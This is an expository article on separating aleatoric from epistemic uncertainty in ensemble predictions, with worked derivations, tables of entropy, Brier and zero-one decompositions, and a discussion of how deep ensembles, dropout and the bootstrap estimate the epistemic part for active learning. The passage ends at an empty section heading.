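# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in ensemble predictions, and which of them should decide what to label next

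## Predicted probabilities, ensembles and choosing what to label

In machine learning, a prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. The outcome may be noisy, so that even a perfect model could give only odds, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. Or the model may have been trained on too little data to estimate the odds well, which they call epistemic uncertainty. The distinction matters in active learning, where an algorithm selects the examples that people will label next. Labelling takes time and money, and labelling examples whose outcomes are pure noise does little to improve the model. Researchers can estimate both kinds of uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of models trained for the same task, and could use those estimates to rank the candidates for labelling.

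### What a class probability leaves out

A classifier assigns an input, such as a news headline or a medical scan, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers do this by computing class probabilities, which are numbers between 0 and 1, one for each class, that add up to 1. A headline might get 0.8 for "about bonds" and 0.2 for "not about bonds". If the classifier is well calibrated, about eight in ten of the headlines that get 0.8 for "about bonds" are about bonds.

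A predicted probability of 0.5 doesn't show how much could be learned from another observation. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate this with a coin in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Suppose one observer knows that the coin is fair, while another treats every bias, from always tails to always heads, as equally likely. Each observer averages over the biases they consider possible, and both give heads a probability of exactly 1/2 on the next toss. If the coin then lands heads, the first observer has nothing to learn from the toss and still gives 1/2 for the next one, while the second applies Bayes' rule and moves to 2/3.

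Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point by asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili can only say fifty-fifty, as with the coin, but a dictionary would remove the uncertainty. The same ambiguity arises with probabilities other than 0.5. Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote an example from Kull and Flach, in which a weather forecaster may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may offer 20% as a best guess from limited data.

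The usual way to turn a set of class probabilities into one measure of uncertainty is entropy, which expresses in bits how spread out the probabilities are:

H(p) = − Σ p(c) log₂ p(c), summed over the classes c.

A prediction that gives one class a probability of 1 has an entropy of 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.47 bits, and an even split between two classes gives 1 bit, the maximum for two classes. Four equally likely classes give 2 bits. Entropy depends only on the predicted probabilities, so a coin known to be fair and a coin about which nothing is known both have an entropy of 1 bit.

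### Ensembles and the mean prediction

The models in an ensemble are called its members. They usually share a design and a training set but start from different random settings or see the data in a different order, so they end up as different models that fit the training data about equally well. The standard version for neural networks is the deep ensemble. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) dates it to a 2017 paper by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues. Training many large networks takes a lot of computation, and some substitutes need less. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) trained one network and switched off a random part of it each time they ran it on an input, so that every run behaved like a slightly different model.

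Either way, the procedure for a new input is the same. Each member computes its own class probabilities, and the ensemble averages them class by class. With M members,

mean prediction for class c = (1/M) × (p₁(c) + p₂(c) + … + p_M(c)).

Suppose a three-member ensemble gives the positive class probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 for one input, and 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for another. The mean prediction is 0.5 for both inputs, with an entropy of 1 bit, but the members agree that both classes are equally likely for the first input and disagree about the second. Averaging removes this difference. Hüllermeier and Waegeman likewise note that the epistemic part is "averaged out" in Bayesian prediction, which averages over all possible models, weighted by how plausible the data makes each one. In an ensemble, the members' separate predictions still contain it.

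### One round of active learning

Classifying text was an early test of whether a learner could choose its own training examples. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, started from a problem of rare categories. If one text in a thousand belongs to the category of interest and there is money to label 500, a random sample will usually contain no member of the category at all, and a classifier cannot learn a distinction from one side of it. Their remedy has become the standard loop, known as pool-based active learning because the learner picks from a fixed pool of unlabelled examples:

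1. Train a classifier on the examples labelled so far.
2. Run it on every example in the pool and compute a selection score for each.
3. Ask a person to label the examples with the highest scores, and move them from the pool to the training set.
4. Train the classifier again, and repeat until the labelling budget runs out.

In Lewis and Gale's experiment, the pool held 319,463 headlines from the Associated Press newswire. Each of the ten categories covered between 7 and 49 headlines in 10,000. Each run began with three headlines known to belong to the target category and added four labels in each of 249 rounds, for a total of 999 labelled headlines. The labels already existed, so the researchers simulated the human teacher by looking them up. They noted that one label per round would be ideal in principle. Larger batches save computation, but they require choosing several examples before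 the classifier has learned from any of them.

Everything in this loop except step 2 is routine. The score decides what the money buys.

### Scores that use only the class probabilities

Lewis and Gale chose the headlines whose predicted probability lay closest to 0.5, two just above it and two just below, and named the method uncertainty sampling. Nguyen, Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021), in *How to measure uncertainty in uncertainty sampling for active learning*, list three common scores of this type:

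- **Entropy** of the class probabilities, highest first. With an ensemble, this means the entropy of the mean prediction, and the method is entropy sampling.
- **Least confidence**, which is 1 minus the probability of the most likely class, highest first.
- **Margin**, the gap between the two most likely classes, smallest first.

With two classes, least confidence, margin and entropy all rank examples in the same order. If m is the larger of the two probabilities, least confidence is 1 − m and the margin is m − (1 − m), or 2m − 1. Entropy falls steadily as m rises from 0.5 to 1. All three scores therefore prioritize examples for labeling from the smallest m to the largest.

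| Probability of the positive class | Entropy (bits) | Least confidence | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

With three or more classes, the margin, entropy and least-confidence scores can rank inputs differently. Compare an input with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to one with 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The margin score ranks the first higher for labelling because its top two classes are tied. Entropy ranks the second higher (1.5 bits against 1) because its probability is spread over all three classes. Least confidence ranks them equally.

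A different method, which Lewis and Gale called relevance sampling, ranks examples by the predicted probability itself, with the example most likely to be positive first. In the table it would put 0.99 at the top and 0.10 at the bottom, whereas the uncertainty scores treat 0.90 and 0.10 alike. It suits someone searching an archive, who wants relevant documents now and cares little about the classifier. Its weakness for training is that, as the classifier improves, the top picks are more often examples it already gets right.

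Their results support this. They measured quality by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true members found with the share of flagged items that are true members. With 999 labels, uncertainty sampling scored 0.65 on headlines about Burma, compared with 0.20 for relevance sampling. On box-office news, the scores were 0.70 and 0.48. Uncertainty sampling had the higher average score in all ten categories, although no method worked well in one of them. In most categories, random selection needed at least 100,000 labels to match what uncertainty sampling achieved with fewer than 1,000, and in some cases it needed up to 500 times as many.

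The 500-fold reduction in labelled data somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the learner handled large training sets badly. In six of the ten categories, the classifier trained on 999 chosen headlines did better than the same classifier trained on all 319,463, which should not happen if a learner makes good use of its data. Lewis and Gale suspected that their program kept too many word features when the training set was large. This problem does not affect the advantage over relevance sampling, since both methods used equally small sets.

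A score that depends only on class probabilities can also trap the learner on a single input, as Nguyen and colleagues show with a small constructed example. Two yes-or-no features give four possible inputs, and the pool contains unlimited copies of each. At one input the true odds are 60 to 40, closer to even than at any other. Entropy sampling eventually selects this input again and again, although more labels cannot change its true odds. The repeated labels also distort predictions elsewhere, because the learner is naive Bayes, a simple classifier that estimates overall class frequencies from its training set, which now consists largely of copies of one input. At another input, where class 0 has a true probability of 0.63, the learner estimates 0.45 and predicts the wrong class.

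The case is artificial, and naive Bayes is unusually sensitive to a skewed sample. Nguyen and colleagues also found similar damage when they replaced entropy with a score meant to detect insufficient evidence, so the failure is partly due to letting any score choose the training data. But the failure starts with using the labeling budget on an input whose uncertainty will never go away, which happens because entropy doesn't distinguish between sources of uncertainty.

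### The words aleatoric and epistemic

The names for the two kinds of uncertainty came to machine learning from engineering. Analysts of earthquake hazard have used them widely since the 1980s, according to *Classification of Aleatory Variability and Epistemic Uncertainty for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analyses*. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues gave an influential account of them in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (1997), a guide written with nuclear power plants in mind. They suggested imagining several thousand years of earthquake records for a site. Analysts would then know how often earthquakes of each size occur there, so nearly all the epistemic uncertainty would disappear. The strongest shaking in the coming year would still be a matter of chance, and this remaining uncertainty is aleatory (the engineers' spelling of "aleatoric"). Budnitz and colleagues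 preferred the two unfamiliar words because "uncertainty" already had several meanings. They also admitted that the border between the two was "somewhat arbitrary", since a more elaborate model might explain some of what they were treating as chance.

A few machine learning papers used the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" in 2012 and 2014, but *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2025) traces their popularity to Gal's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016), and to two 2017 papers, one of them by Kendall and Gal. Kendall and Gal define aleatoric uncertainty as "noise inherent in the observations" and epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about the model, which enough data would remove. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review for physicists, warns that the distinction can be ambiguous and that researchers do not always use the terms consistently.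 Gillis and Trappenberg describe the split as a modelling convention, since the same variability may count as aleatoric under one choice of model and input features and as epistemic under another.

For many decisions, the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is irrelevant. *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a National Research Council panel's review of the earthquake guide, gives the example of a bet on a coin. Before the toss, the uncertainty is aleatory. Once the coin has landed under someone's hand, the uncertainty is epistemic, because the answer exists but the bettor does not know it, yet no sensible person would change the bet. The distinction matters when deciding whether to pay for more information, because it is worth paying to see the covered coin, but no payment can reveal the result of a toss that has not happened. The panel accepted that estimates of epistemic uncertainty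 help analysts decide where further data would be most useful, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman name active learning as a case in which the source of the uncertainty matters.

Entropy sampling gives the same rank to two examples whose mean prediction is 0.5, even if the ensemble members all predict 0.5 on one and disagree sharply on the other. In 2019 Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier conjectured that an example's epistemic uncertainty is a better guide to its usefulness than its aleatoric uncertainty, and Nguyen, Shaker and Hüllermeier later extended this work. If the conjecture is right, active learning should rank the pool by the members' disagreement rather than by the entropy of their average prediction.

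## Dividing the entropy of a prediction into two parts

A learner that ranks a pool by disagreement usually scores each input by the entropy of the members' mean prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. This score is 0 when all members give the same probabilities, and it grows as their probabilities move apart.

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, measured aleatoric uncertainty by the average entropy and epistemic uncertainty by the rest of the prediction's entropy. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, explain the reasoning. If someone knew the true class probabilities for an input, no epistemic uncertainty would remain, and the entropy of those probabilities would measure the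 noise. Nobody knows them, so the best available substitute is the entropy averaged over the candidates.

### Deriving the identity

Write p_m(c) for the probability that member m gives to class c, and p̄(c) for the mean prediction. The total uncertainty is

H(p̄) = − Σ_c p̄(c) log₂ p̄(c).

The p̄(c) in front of each logarithm is an average of the members' probabilities. Writing out that average, and leaving the logarithm alone, gives

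H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m [ − Σ_c p_m(c) log₂ p̄(c) ].

The expression in brackets is a cross-entropy. If −log₂ of an event's predicted probability measures how surprising the event is, then the cross-entropy is the average surprise of someone who forecasts with the mean prediction while the labels follow member m's odds. Some of that surprise would remain even if the forecaster switched to member m's odds. To separate it out, replace log₂ p̄(c) with log₂ p_m(c) − log₂ [p_m(c) / p̄(c)]:

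H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + (1/M) Σ_m Σ_c p_m(c) log₂ [p_m(c) / p̄(c)].

The last sum over classes is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of member m from the mean, KL(p_m ‖ p̄). It is the extra surprise from forecasting with the mean when member m is right. The derivation is exact and doesn't depend on how the members were trained, so the identity holds for any set of predictions, including bad ones.

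The divergence is never negative. For any positive x, ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Putting x = p̄(c) / p_m(c) gives

−KL(p_m ‖ p̄) = Σ_c p_m(c) log₂ [p̄(c) / p_m(c)] ≤ (1/ln 2) Σ_c [p̄(c) − p_m(c)] = 0,

because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The average divergence is therefore 0 only if every member matches the mean exactly. With two classes there is also a picture of this. Plotted against the probability of the positive class, entropy forms a dome with its top at 0.5. Each member is a point on the dome, and the average of several points on a dome lies below its surface. The gap between that average and the surface directly above it is the disagreement.

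### Why the remainder is a mutual information

Mutual information is the expected reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from learning another. Suppose we pick one ensemble member at random and draw a label from its probabilities. Someone who doesn't know which member we picked can only use the mean prediction, so their uncertainty about the label is H(p̄). If they know the member, their uncertainty is H(p_m), which averages (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) over the ensemble. H(p̄) minus this average is the mutual information between the label and the identity of the member.

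Depeweg and colleagues worked with a posterior, the probability distribution over models after seeing the data, and not with a handful of members. Their formula has the same form, with averages over the posterior in place of averages over members, and its last term is the mutual information between the label and the model's parameters. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, treats the ensemble version as an approximation to this one, with the members as samples from the models that training could have produced. For M members the three quantities are:

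- total uncertainty = H(p̄)
- aleatoric uncertainty = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m)
- epistemic uncertainty = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) = (1/M) Σ_m KL(p_m ‖ p̄)

The last quantity is the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the members' predictions. It takes almost no computation once those predictions are available.

### Three inputs and five members

Suppose a five-member ensemble assigns the following probabilities to the positive class for three inputs. Uncertainties are in bits, rounded to three decimals.

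| Input | Members' probabilities | Mean | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.575 | 0.425 |
| C | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.93, 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.722 | 0.215 | 0.506 |

For input B, the members' average entropy is (4 × 0.469 + 1) / 5 = 0.575, so disagreement accounts for the remaining 0.425 of the total.

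Entropy sampling ranks A and B joint first and C last, because the mean prediction for C is fairly confident. Mutual information ranks C first, B second and A last, so a learner using it would label C next.

The average divergence behind C's high score comes mostly from the fifth member, whose prediction of 0.10 diverges from the mean by 1.65 bits. None of the other four diverges by more than 0.27 bits, and without the fifth member the mutual information would be only 0.02 bits. Input B depends much less on any single member, since its mutual information stays at or above 0.37 bits whichever one is removed. C therefore ranks first because of one member, whose disagreement could reflect a real gap in the training data or a badly trained network.

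Mutual information is symmetric, so it also measures how much a label is expected to reduce uncertainty about which member is right. Before anyone labels input B, each member has a probability of 1/5, and the entropy over members is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If the label is positive, Bayes' rule changes the five probabilities to 0.36, 0.36, 0.20, 0.04 and 0.04, whose entropy is 1.90 bits. A negative label gives the same probabilities but reverses their order. Either way, the entropy falls by 0.42 bits, the same figure as in the table. A label for input A would leave all five members at 1/5, since each gave it the same probability.

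The ranking by disagreement can differ only so much from the ranking by entropy. Smith and Gal (2018) point out in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* that mutual information can never exceed the entropy of the mean prediction, because it equals that entropy minus the members' average entropy, which cannot be negative. An input with a mean prediction of 0.99 therefore has at most 0.08 bits of mutual information, however much the members differ. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) give a second upper limit in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, the logarithm of the number of classes or the number of members, whichever is smaller. With two classes, that limit is 1 bit. Five members can reach at most 0.97 bits, when three are certain of one class and two are certain of the other, because an odd number cannot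 divide evenly between two classes.

### Predicting a number instead of a class

In regression the outcome is a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, and researchers more often measure uncertainty by variance than by entropy. Each member predicts a mean μ_m and a noise variance σ_m². Kendall and Gal trained networks to produce both by minimising, over the training examples,

(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ².

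A large σ² shrinks the penalty for an error but increases the second term, so predicting high noise lowers the loss only where errors are large. The network needs no labels for how noisy each example is.

Now draw an outcome from a randomly chosen member. Its squared distance from the ensemble's mean μ̄ has an expected value of σ_m² + (μ_m − μ̄)² for member m. Averaging over the members gives the law of total variance:

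total variance = (1/M) Σ_m σ_m² + (1/M) Σ_m (μ_m − μ̄)².

The average noise variance is the aleatoric part, and the variance of the members' means is the epistemic part. If five members forecast 17, 19, 20, 21 and 23 degrees, each with a noise variance of 4, the means also have a variance of 4, so the total variance is 8.

Depeweg and colleagues give this decomposition alongside the one based on entropy. The two are closely linked when the noise is Gaussian, meaning that it follows a bell curve. The entropy of a Gaussian with variance σ² is ½ log₂(2πeσ²), which Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, use (with natural logarithms) for the aleatoric term. Suppose all members have the same noise variance σ² and their means also follow a bell curve, with variance v. The averaged prediction is then Gaussian with variance σ² + v, and subtracting one entropy from the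 other gives

mutual information = ½ log₂(1 + v/σ²).

Mutual information depends on the size of the disagreement relative to the noise. In the temperature example v/σ² is 1, which gives half a bit. For five separate members the formula gives an upper limit, because a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same variance. If another input has a variance of 1 between the members' means and a noise variance of 0.25, the formula gives 1.16 bits. The temperature example therefore ranks lower by mutual information, even though the variance of its means is four times as large. Ranking by mutual information makes sense if the aim is to find out which member is right, since a noisy measurement does little to separate two members even when they are several degrees apart.

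The entropy of a mixture of Gaussians has no simple formula. Depeweg and colleagues estimated it by drawing many outcomes from the model and measuring how close together they were. They tried the method on an artificial curve, 7 sin(x), with noise whose size also depended on x. The 750 training inputs clustered around −4, 0 and 4, with few in between. The epistemic term was high in the gaps between the clusters, where another example would help most, but the total uncertainty did not identify those gaps.

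Both scarce data and behaviour that was harder to learn raised the epistemic term. In a second problem, a simulated two-dimensional system with 7,500 recorded movements, data was scarcest in one corner but the epistemic term was highest in another. There the system jumped back to its starting edge whenever it crossed a boundary, and the model needed more examples to learn this. These were small problems with known answers, and Depeweg and colleagues cautioned that in more complicated problems the most informative inputs may not lie where data is scarce.

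Variance and mutual information are similarly linked in classification. Smith and Gal noticed that several researchers had used the variance of the members' class probabilities as a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty, with good results. They expanded the logarithms in the mutual information as a series and found that the leading term is this variance, up to a constant. They thought this could explain why the rough measure worked.

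The approximation hides one difference, however. When the members are close together, a series around their mean gives, for two classes,

mutual information ≈ variance of p_m / [2 ln 2 × p̄(1 − p̄)].

The denominator shrinks as the mean approaches 0 or 1, so the same spread gives more mutual information there. Two members at 0.4 and 0.6 have a mutual information of 0.029 bits, while two at 0.7 and 0.9, which are equally far apart, have 0.047 bits. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) treats this as a defect, on the grounds that the members' knowledge has not changed, and prefers measures based on variance. The increase can also be seen as appropriate, because labels make it easier to tell an error rate of 30% from one of 10% than to tell 40% from 60%.

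### One decomposition for every loss

Entropy and variance are two cases of a more general construction, which starts from a scoring rule. A scoring rule sets the loss ℓ(q, c) for predicting the class probabilities q when class c occurs. If the labels actually follow probabilities p, the expected loss is

L(q, p) = Σ_c p(c) ℓ(q, c).

The rule is proper if L(p, p) ≤ L(q, p) for every q, so that a forecaster can never do better than to report the probabilities they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. Some natural-looking losses are not proper, such as the absolute difference between the predicted probability of rain and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain). Under this loss, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% minimizes their expected loss by announcing 100%.

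Kotelevskii and Panov (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, start from the loss that a prediction would really incur. They split it into the loss that remains even with the true probabilities, which no model can avoid, and the excess caused by predicting something else. The true probabilities are unknown, so they let the ensemble's members stand in for them. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, present the same construction, which they developed independently:

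- total uncertainty = (1/M) Σ_m L(p̄, p_m), the expected loss from predicting with the mean
- aleatoric uncertainty = (1/M) Σ_m L(p_m, p_m), the expected loss if someone revealed the right member before each prediction
- epistemic uncertainty = the difference between them

For any proper loss, the difference is never negative, because no prediction can have a lower expected loss than p_m when the labels follow p_m. With the log loss, −log₂ q(c), the total is the average cross-entropy from the derivation above, and the three quantities are the familiar entropies and mutual information. For a numerical outcome, using the squared error of the predicted mean as the loss gives the law of total variance. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) extends the approach to a score that compares the whole predicted distribution with the outcome.

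Hofman and colleagues consider two alternatives to the log loss for classification. The Brier loss is the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, coded as 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the others. The zero-one loss is 1 if the most probable class is wrong and 0 if it is right. The zero-one loss is proper but not strictly proper, since predictions of 0.6 and 0.9 for the same class always incur the same loss.

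| Loss | Total | Aleatoric, averaged over members | Epistemic, averaged over members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | H(p̄) | H(p_m) | KL(p_m ‖ p̄) |
| Brier | 1 − Σ_c p̄(c)² | 1 − Σ_c p_m(c)² | Σ_c [p_m(c) − p̄(c)]² |
| Zero-one | 1 − highest p̄(c) | 1 − highest p_m(c) | highest p_m(c) − p_m(class favoured by the mean) |

For the Brier and zero-one losses, the aleatoric term is the probability of guessing the wrong class. With the Brier loss, the guess is drawn at random according to the true class probabilities, and with the zero-one loss, it is always the most probable class. Both calculations use the members' probabilities in place of the true ones.

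For input A the epistemic term is 0 under all three losses. Inputs B and C come out as follows.

| Loss | B: total | B: aleatoric | B: epistemic | C: total | C: aleatoric | C: epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log (bits) | 1.000 | 0.575 | 0.425 | 0.722 | 0.215 | 0.506 |
| Brier | 0.500 | 0.244 | 0.256 | 0.320 | 0.074 | 0.246 |
| Zero-one | 0.500 | 0.180 | 0.320 | 0.200 | 0.040 | 0.160 |

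The rows use different scales, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. C has more epistemic uncertainty than B under the log loss, but B has slightly more under the Brier loss and twice as much under the zero-one loss. "Epistemic uncertainty" therefore names a family of measures, and a learner that labels the input with the most of it would label C or B depending on the loss its designer chose.

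The zero-one result is the easiest to check by hand. For input C, the mean favours the positive class. Four members agree, but the fifth gives 0.9 to the negative class and 0.1 to the positive one, so following the majority raises its expected loss by 0.8. Averaged over the five members, this is 0.16. For input B, the mean is tied, and whichever class the ensemble picks, two members put 0.9 on the other one, which gives 2 × 0.8 / 5 = 0.32. Neither figure depends on how confident the agreeing members are.

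The log loss ranks C first because it penalizes misplaced confidence so heavily. In C, the mean gives the negative class a probability of 0.2, while the dissenting member gives it 0.9. Under the Brier loss, this member's squared difference from the mean is 0.98, about three times the 0.32 for each of B's four confident members, but less than their total. Under the log loss, the figures are 1.65 and 0.53 bits, again a ratio of about three, but C's other four members add 0.88 bits in total, which is enough to put C first. Under the Brier loss they add only 0.25. Their probabilities of 0.93 and 0.99 are close to 1, where mutual information gives more weight to the same difference in probability.

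*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2024) had earlier given a reason to want a measure that ignores such differences. If a learner knows only that the positive class has a probability above one half, the outcome is still quite uncertain, but predicting "positive" is the best decision whatever the exact probability. Further labels for this input would be wasted for someone who only needs the most probable class, but not for someone who needs accurate probabilities. An insurer setting a price, for example, would care whether the member that gives the positive class a probability of 0.99 or the one that gives it 0.55 was right. These two members have a zero-one epistemic uncertainty of 0, but their mutual information is 0.24 bits.

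Alamri and colleagues conclude that uncertainty measures generally follow from modelling decisions and do not need separate definitions. On this view, the log and Brier rankings disagree without contradiction because the two losses penalise the same errors differently. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) likewise argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* that no single measure is best and that the choice should depend on the task, including when the task is selecting examples to label.

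Even after the loss is chosen, there is more than one way to compare the members. In their 2024 paper, Hofman and colleagues compared every member with every other member instead of with the mean. They argued that an agent who is unsure which model is right should predict with one drawn at random, since always predicting the average does not reflect what it believes. For the Brier loss, comparing members in pairs exactly doubles the epistemic term, to 0.512 for B and 0.492 for C, so it cannot change any ranking. For the log loss, it gives 1.01 bits for B and 1.30 for C. These two inputs stay in the same order, but the increase is not a constant multiple, so other pairs of inputs could change places. Kotelevskii and Panov include both versions in their family, along with a third that reverses the direction of the divergence. They also note that if the mean prediction stands in for both the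 truth and the forecast, the epistemic term is always 0, because the two are then identical.

All of these versions compare the members with one another. Alamri and colleagues add a term called bias, which measures the distance between the mean prediction and the true probabilities. With the log loss, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the mean from the truth. If all five members give input A a probability of 0.5 when the true probability is 0.9, the mutual information is 0 and the bias is 0.74 bits. The decomposition would attribute the whole bit of uncertainty to noise, although most of it comes from the members' shared mistake. No calculation on their predictions alone could show this.

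## How an ensemble estimates the two parts, and where its estimate fails

Disagreement between members is a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty only if they agree where the training data determines the answer and differ where it does not. Training tends to produce this pattern. Each member has to fit the training labels to reach a low loss, but its predictions far from any training example don't affect that loss, so they depend on arbitrary factors such as its random initial weights.

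A model with two weights illustrates the mechanism. Suppose it predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has the input (1, 0) and the outcome 2. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, moves w₁ to 2. It never changes w₂, because x₂ is 0 in the example, so w₂ doesn't affect the error. Every member of an ensemble therefore predicts 6 for the input (3, 0), but for (0, 1) each predicts the random value its w₂ started with.

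In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) derives the general formula for linear models with noiseless data and more weights than examples. If the initial weights have variance α², the members' predictions for an input x have variance α²‖Px‖², where Px is the part of x that is perpendicular to every training input. A Bayesian with a prior variance of τ² for the weights would get τ²‖Px‖². The two match only if α equals τ, and α is a setting of the training program. Young checked the formula on ensembles of 256 models, with 60 weights and 20 examples each, and found a median error of 1.9%.

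Young concludes that disagreement tracks the training procedure and not epistemic uncertainty. This objection matters less for choosing what to label, at least in this linear case. The ratio α²/τ² is the same for every input, so the ensemble would rank a pool in the same order as the Bayesian even if all its magnitudes were wrong.

### Where the members' differences come from

The deep ensemble relies on random starting weights in networks far too large for such a formula. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) recommended training five networks by default, each on the whole training set, with its own starting weights and random order of examples. They also recommended a proper scoring rule, such as the log loss, as the training loss. Most of the disagreement between the networks seems to come from the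 starting weights. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) found that varying the order of the data as well as the starting weights of small language models raised disagreement by only about 4%.

A deep ensemble's disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty only if training from random starts produces a representative spread of the models that fit the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed ensembles as a practical, non-Bayesian method and did not claim that they meet this condition. They did point out one advantage over Bayesian averaging, which assumes that one of the candidate models is true and shifts weight towards it as data accumulates. An ensemble keeps combining all its members, which can work better when none of them is true.

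Bagging, an older way to make members differ, trains each member on n examples drawn with replacement from the original n. An example is left out of a member's sample with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is about 37% for large n, so each member trains on about 63% of the distinct examples. The method assumes that the resampled training sets differ roughly as much as fresh data sets from the same source would. It suits learners that always produce the same model from the same data. For neural networks, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made performance worse, and they trained each member on the full training set.

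Monte Carlo dropout, which Kendall and Gal used, needs only one trained network. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting, and programmers normally turn it off for prediction. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) left it on and treated repeated runs as samples of the model's uncertainty. They justified this by showing that training with dropout before every layer of weights is mathematically equivalent to approximate Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, a probabilistic model that places a distribution directly on functions. This equivalence does not show how good the approximation is. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues objected that a posterior has to depend on the data, whereas people often fix the dropout rate in advance. They found it more plausible to regard dropout as an ensemble of networks that share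 their weights.

Sampling from the posterior would make the Bayesian interpretation exact, but it requires a prior over the weights, and the results are only as good as that prior. Standard simulation methods can easily sample the posterior of a model with a few parameters, but exact calculation is infeasible for neural networks. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues add that even exact Bayesian averaging may fail when the test data comes from a different source than the training data.

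### A Bayesian and a frequentist reading of disagreement

The Bayesian reading treats the members as samples from the posterior. Frequentist statistics instead treats the true model as fixed and the training data as random, and asks how much a prediction would change if someone collected the data again. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, showed that the two are closely related in large samples. For two classes and n training examples, they found that

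mutual information ≈ variance of the fitted probability / [2p(1 − p)],

in natural logarithms, where p is the true probability and the variance is taken over repeated data sets. Apart from the unit, this is the approximation that links mutual information to the variance of the members' predictions. The variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so doubling the data halves the mutual information.

Jain and Bates estimate the mutual information, a Bayesian quantity, without a prior. They reweight the training examples at random many times, fit a model to each reweighted set, and compute the mutual information from the fitted models' predictions. They proved that the ratio of this bootstrap estimate to the Bayesian value approaches 1 as the data grows. In a simulated logistic regression, 100 bootstrap fits looked much like 100 posterior samples. The proof assumes that the model class contains the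 true model and that the data can identify the parameters, and Jain and Bates concede that both assumptions are doubtful for deep networks.

A deep ensemble never reweights its data, so it can capture only part of the bootstrap estimate. To measure how much it captures, Jain and Bates trained an ensemble on each reweighted set. Disagreement within each ensemble comes from training randomness, and differences between the ensembles' averages come from the data. Jain and Bates compared both components with the disagreement of an ordinary deep ensemble on four classification tasks. The ratios below are slopes of lines fitted across test inputs.

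| Data set | Members | Data component / training randomness | Deep ensemble / training randomness | Rank correlation of deep ensemble with training randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 4 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 10 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| AG News (news topics) | 10 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

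Training randomness was the larger component in every case, and deep ensembles captured most of it. They still missed a considerable share of the two components combined. On CIFAR-10 the two components add up to 1.21 times the training randomness, and the deep ensemble found 0.94 of that 1.21, or about 78%. For the skin lesions, with only 900 training images, it found about 54% of the total.

Jain and Bates infer that training a bigger ensemble may be a better way to reduce uncertainty than collecting more data. But their experiments did not vary the amount of data within a task, so they do not show how much of the training randomness new labels would remove. In the two-weight model, all the disagreement about the input (0, 1) is training randomness, and a single label for that input eliminates it.

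### Mistakes that the members share

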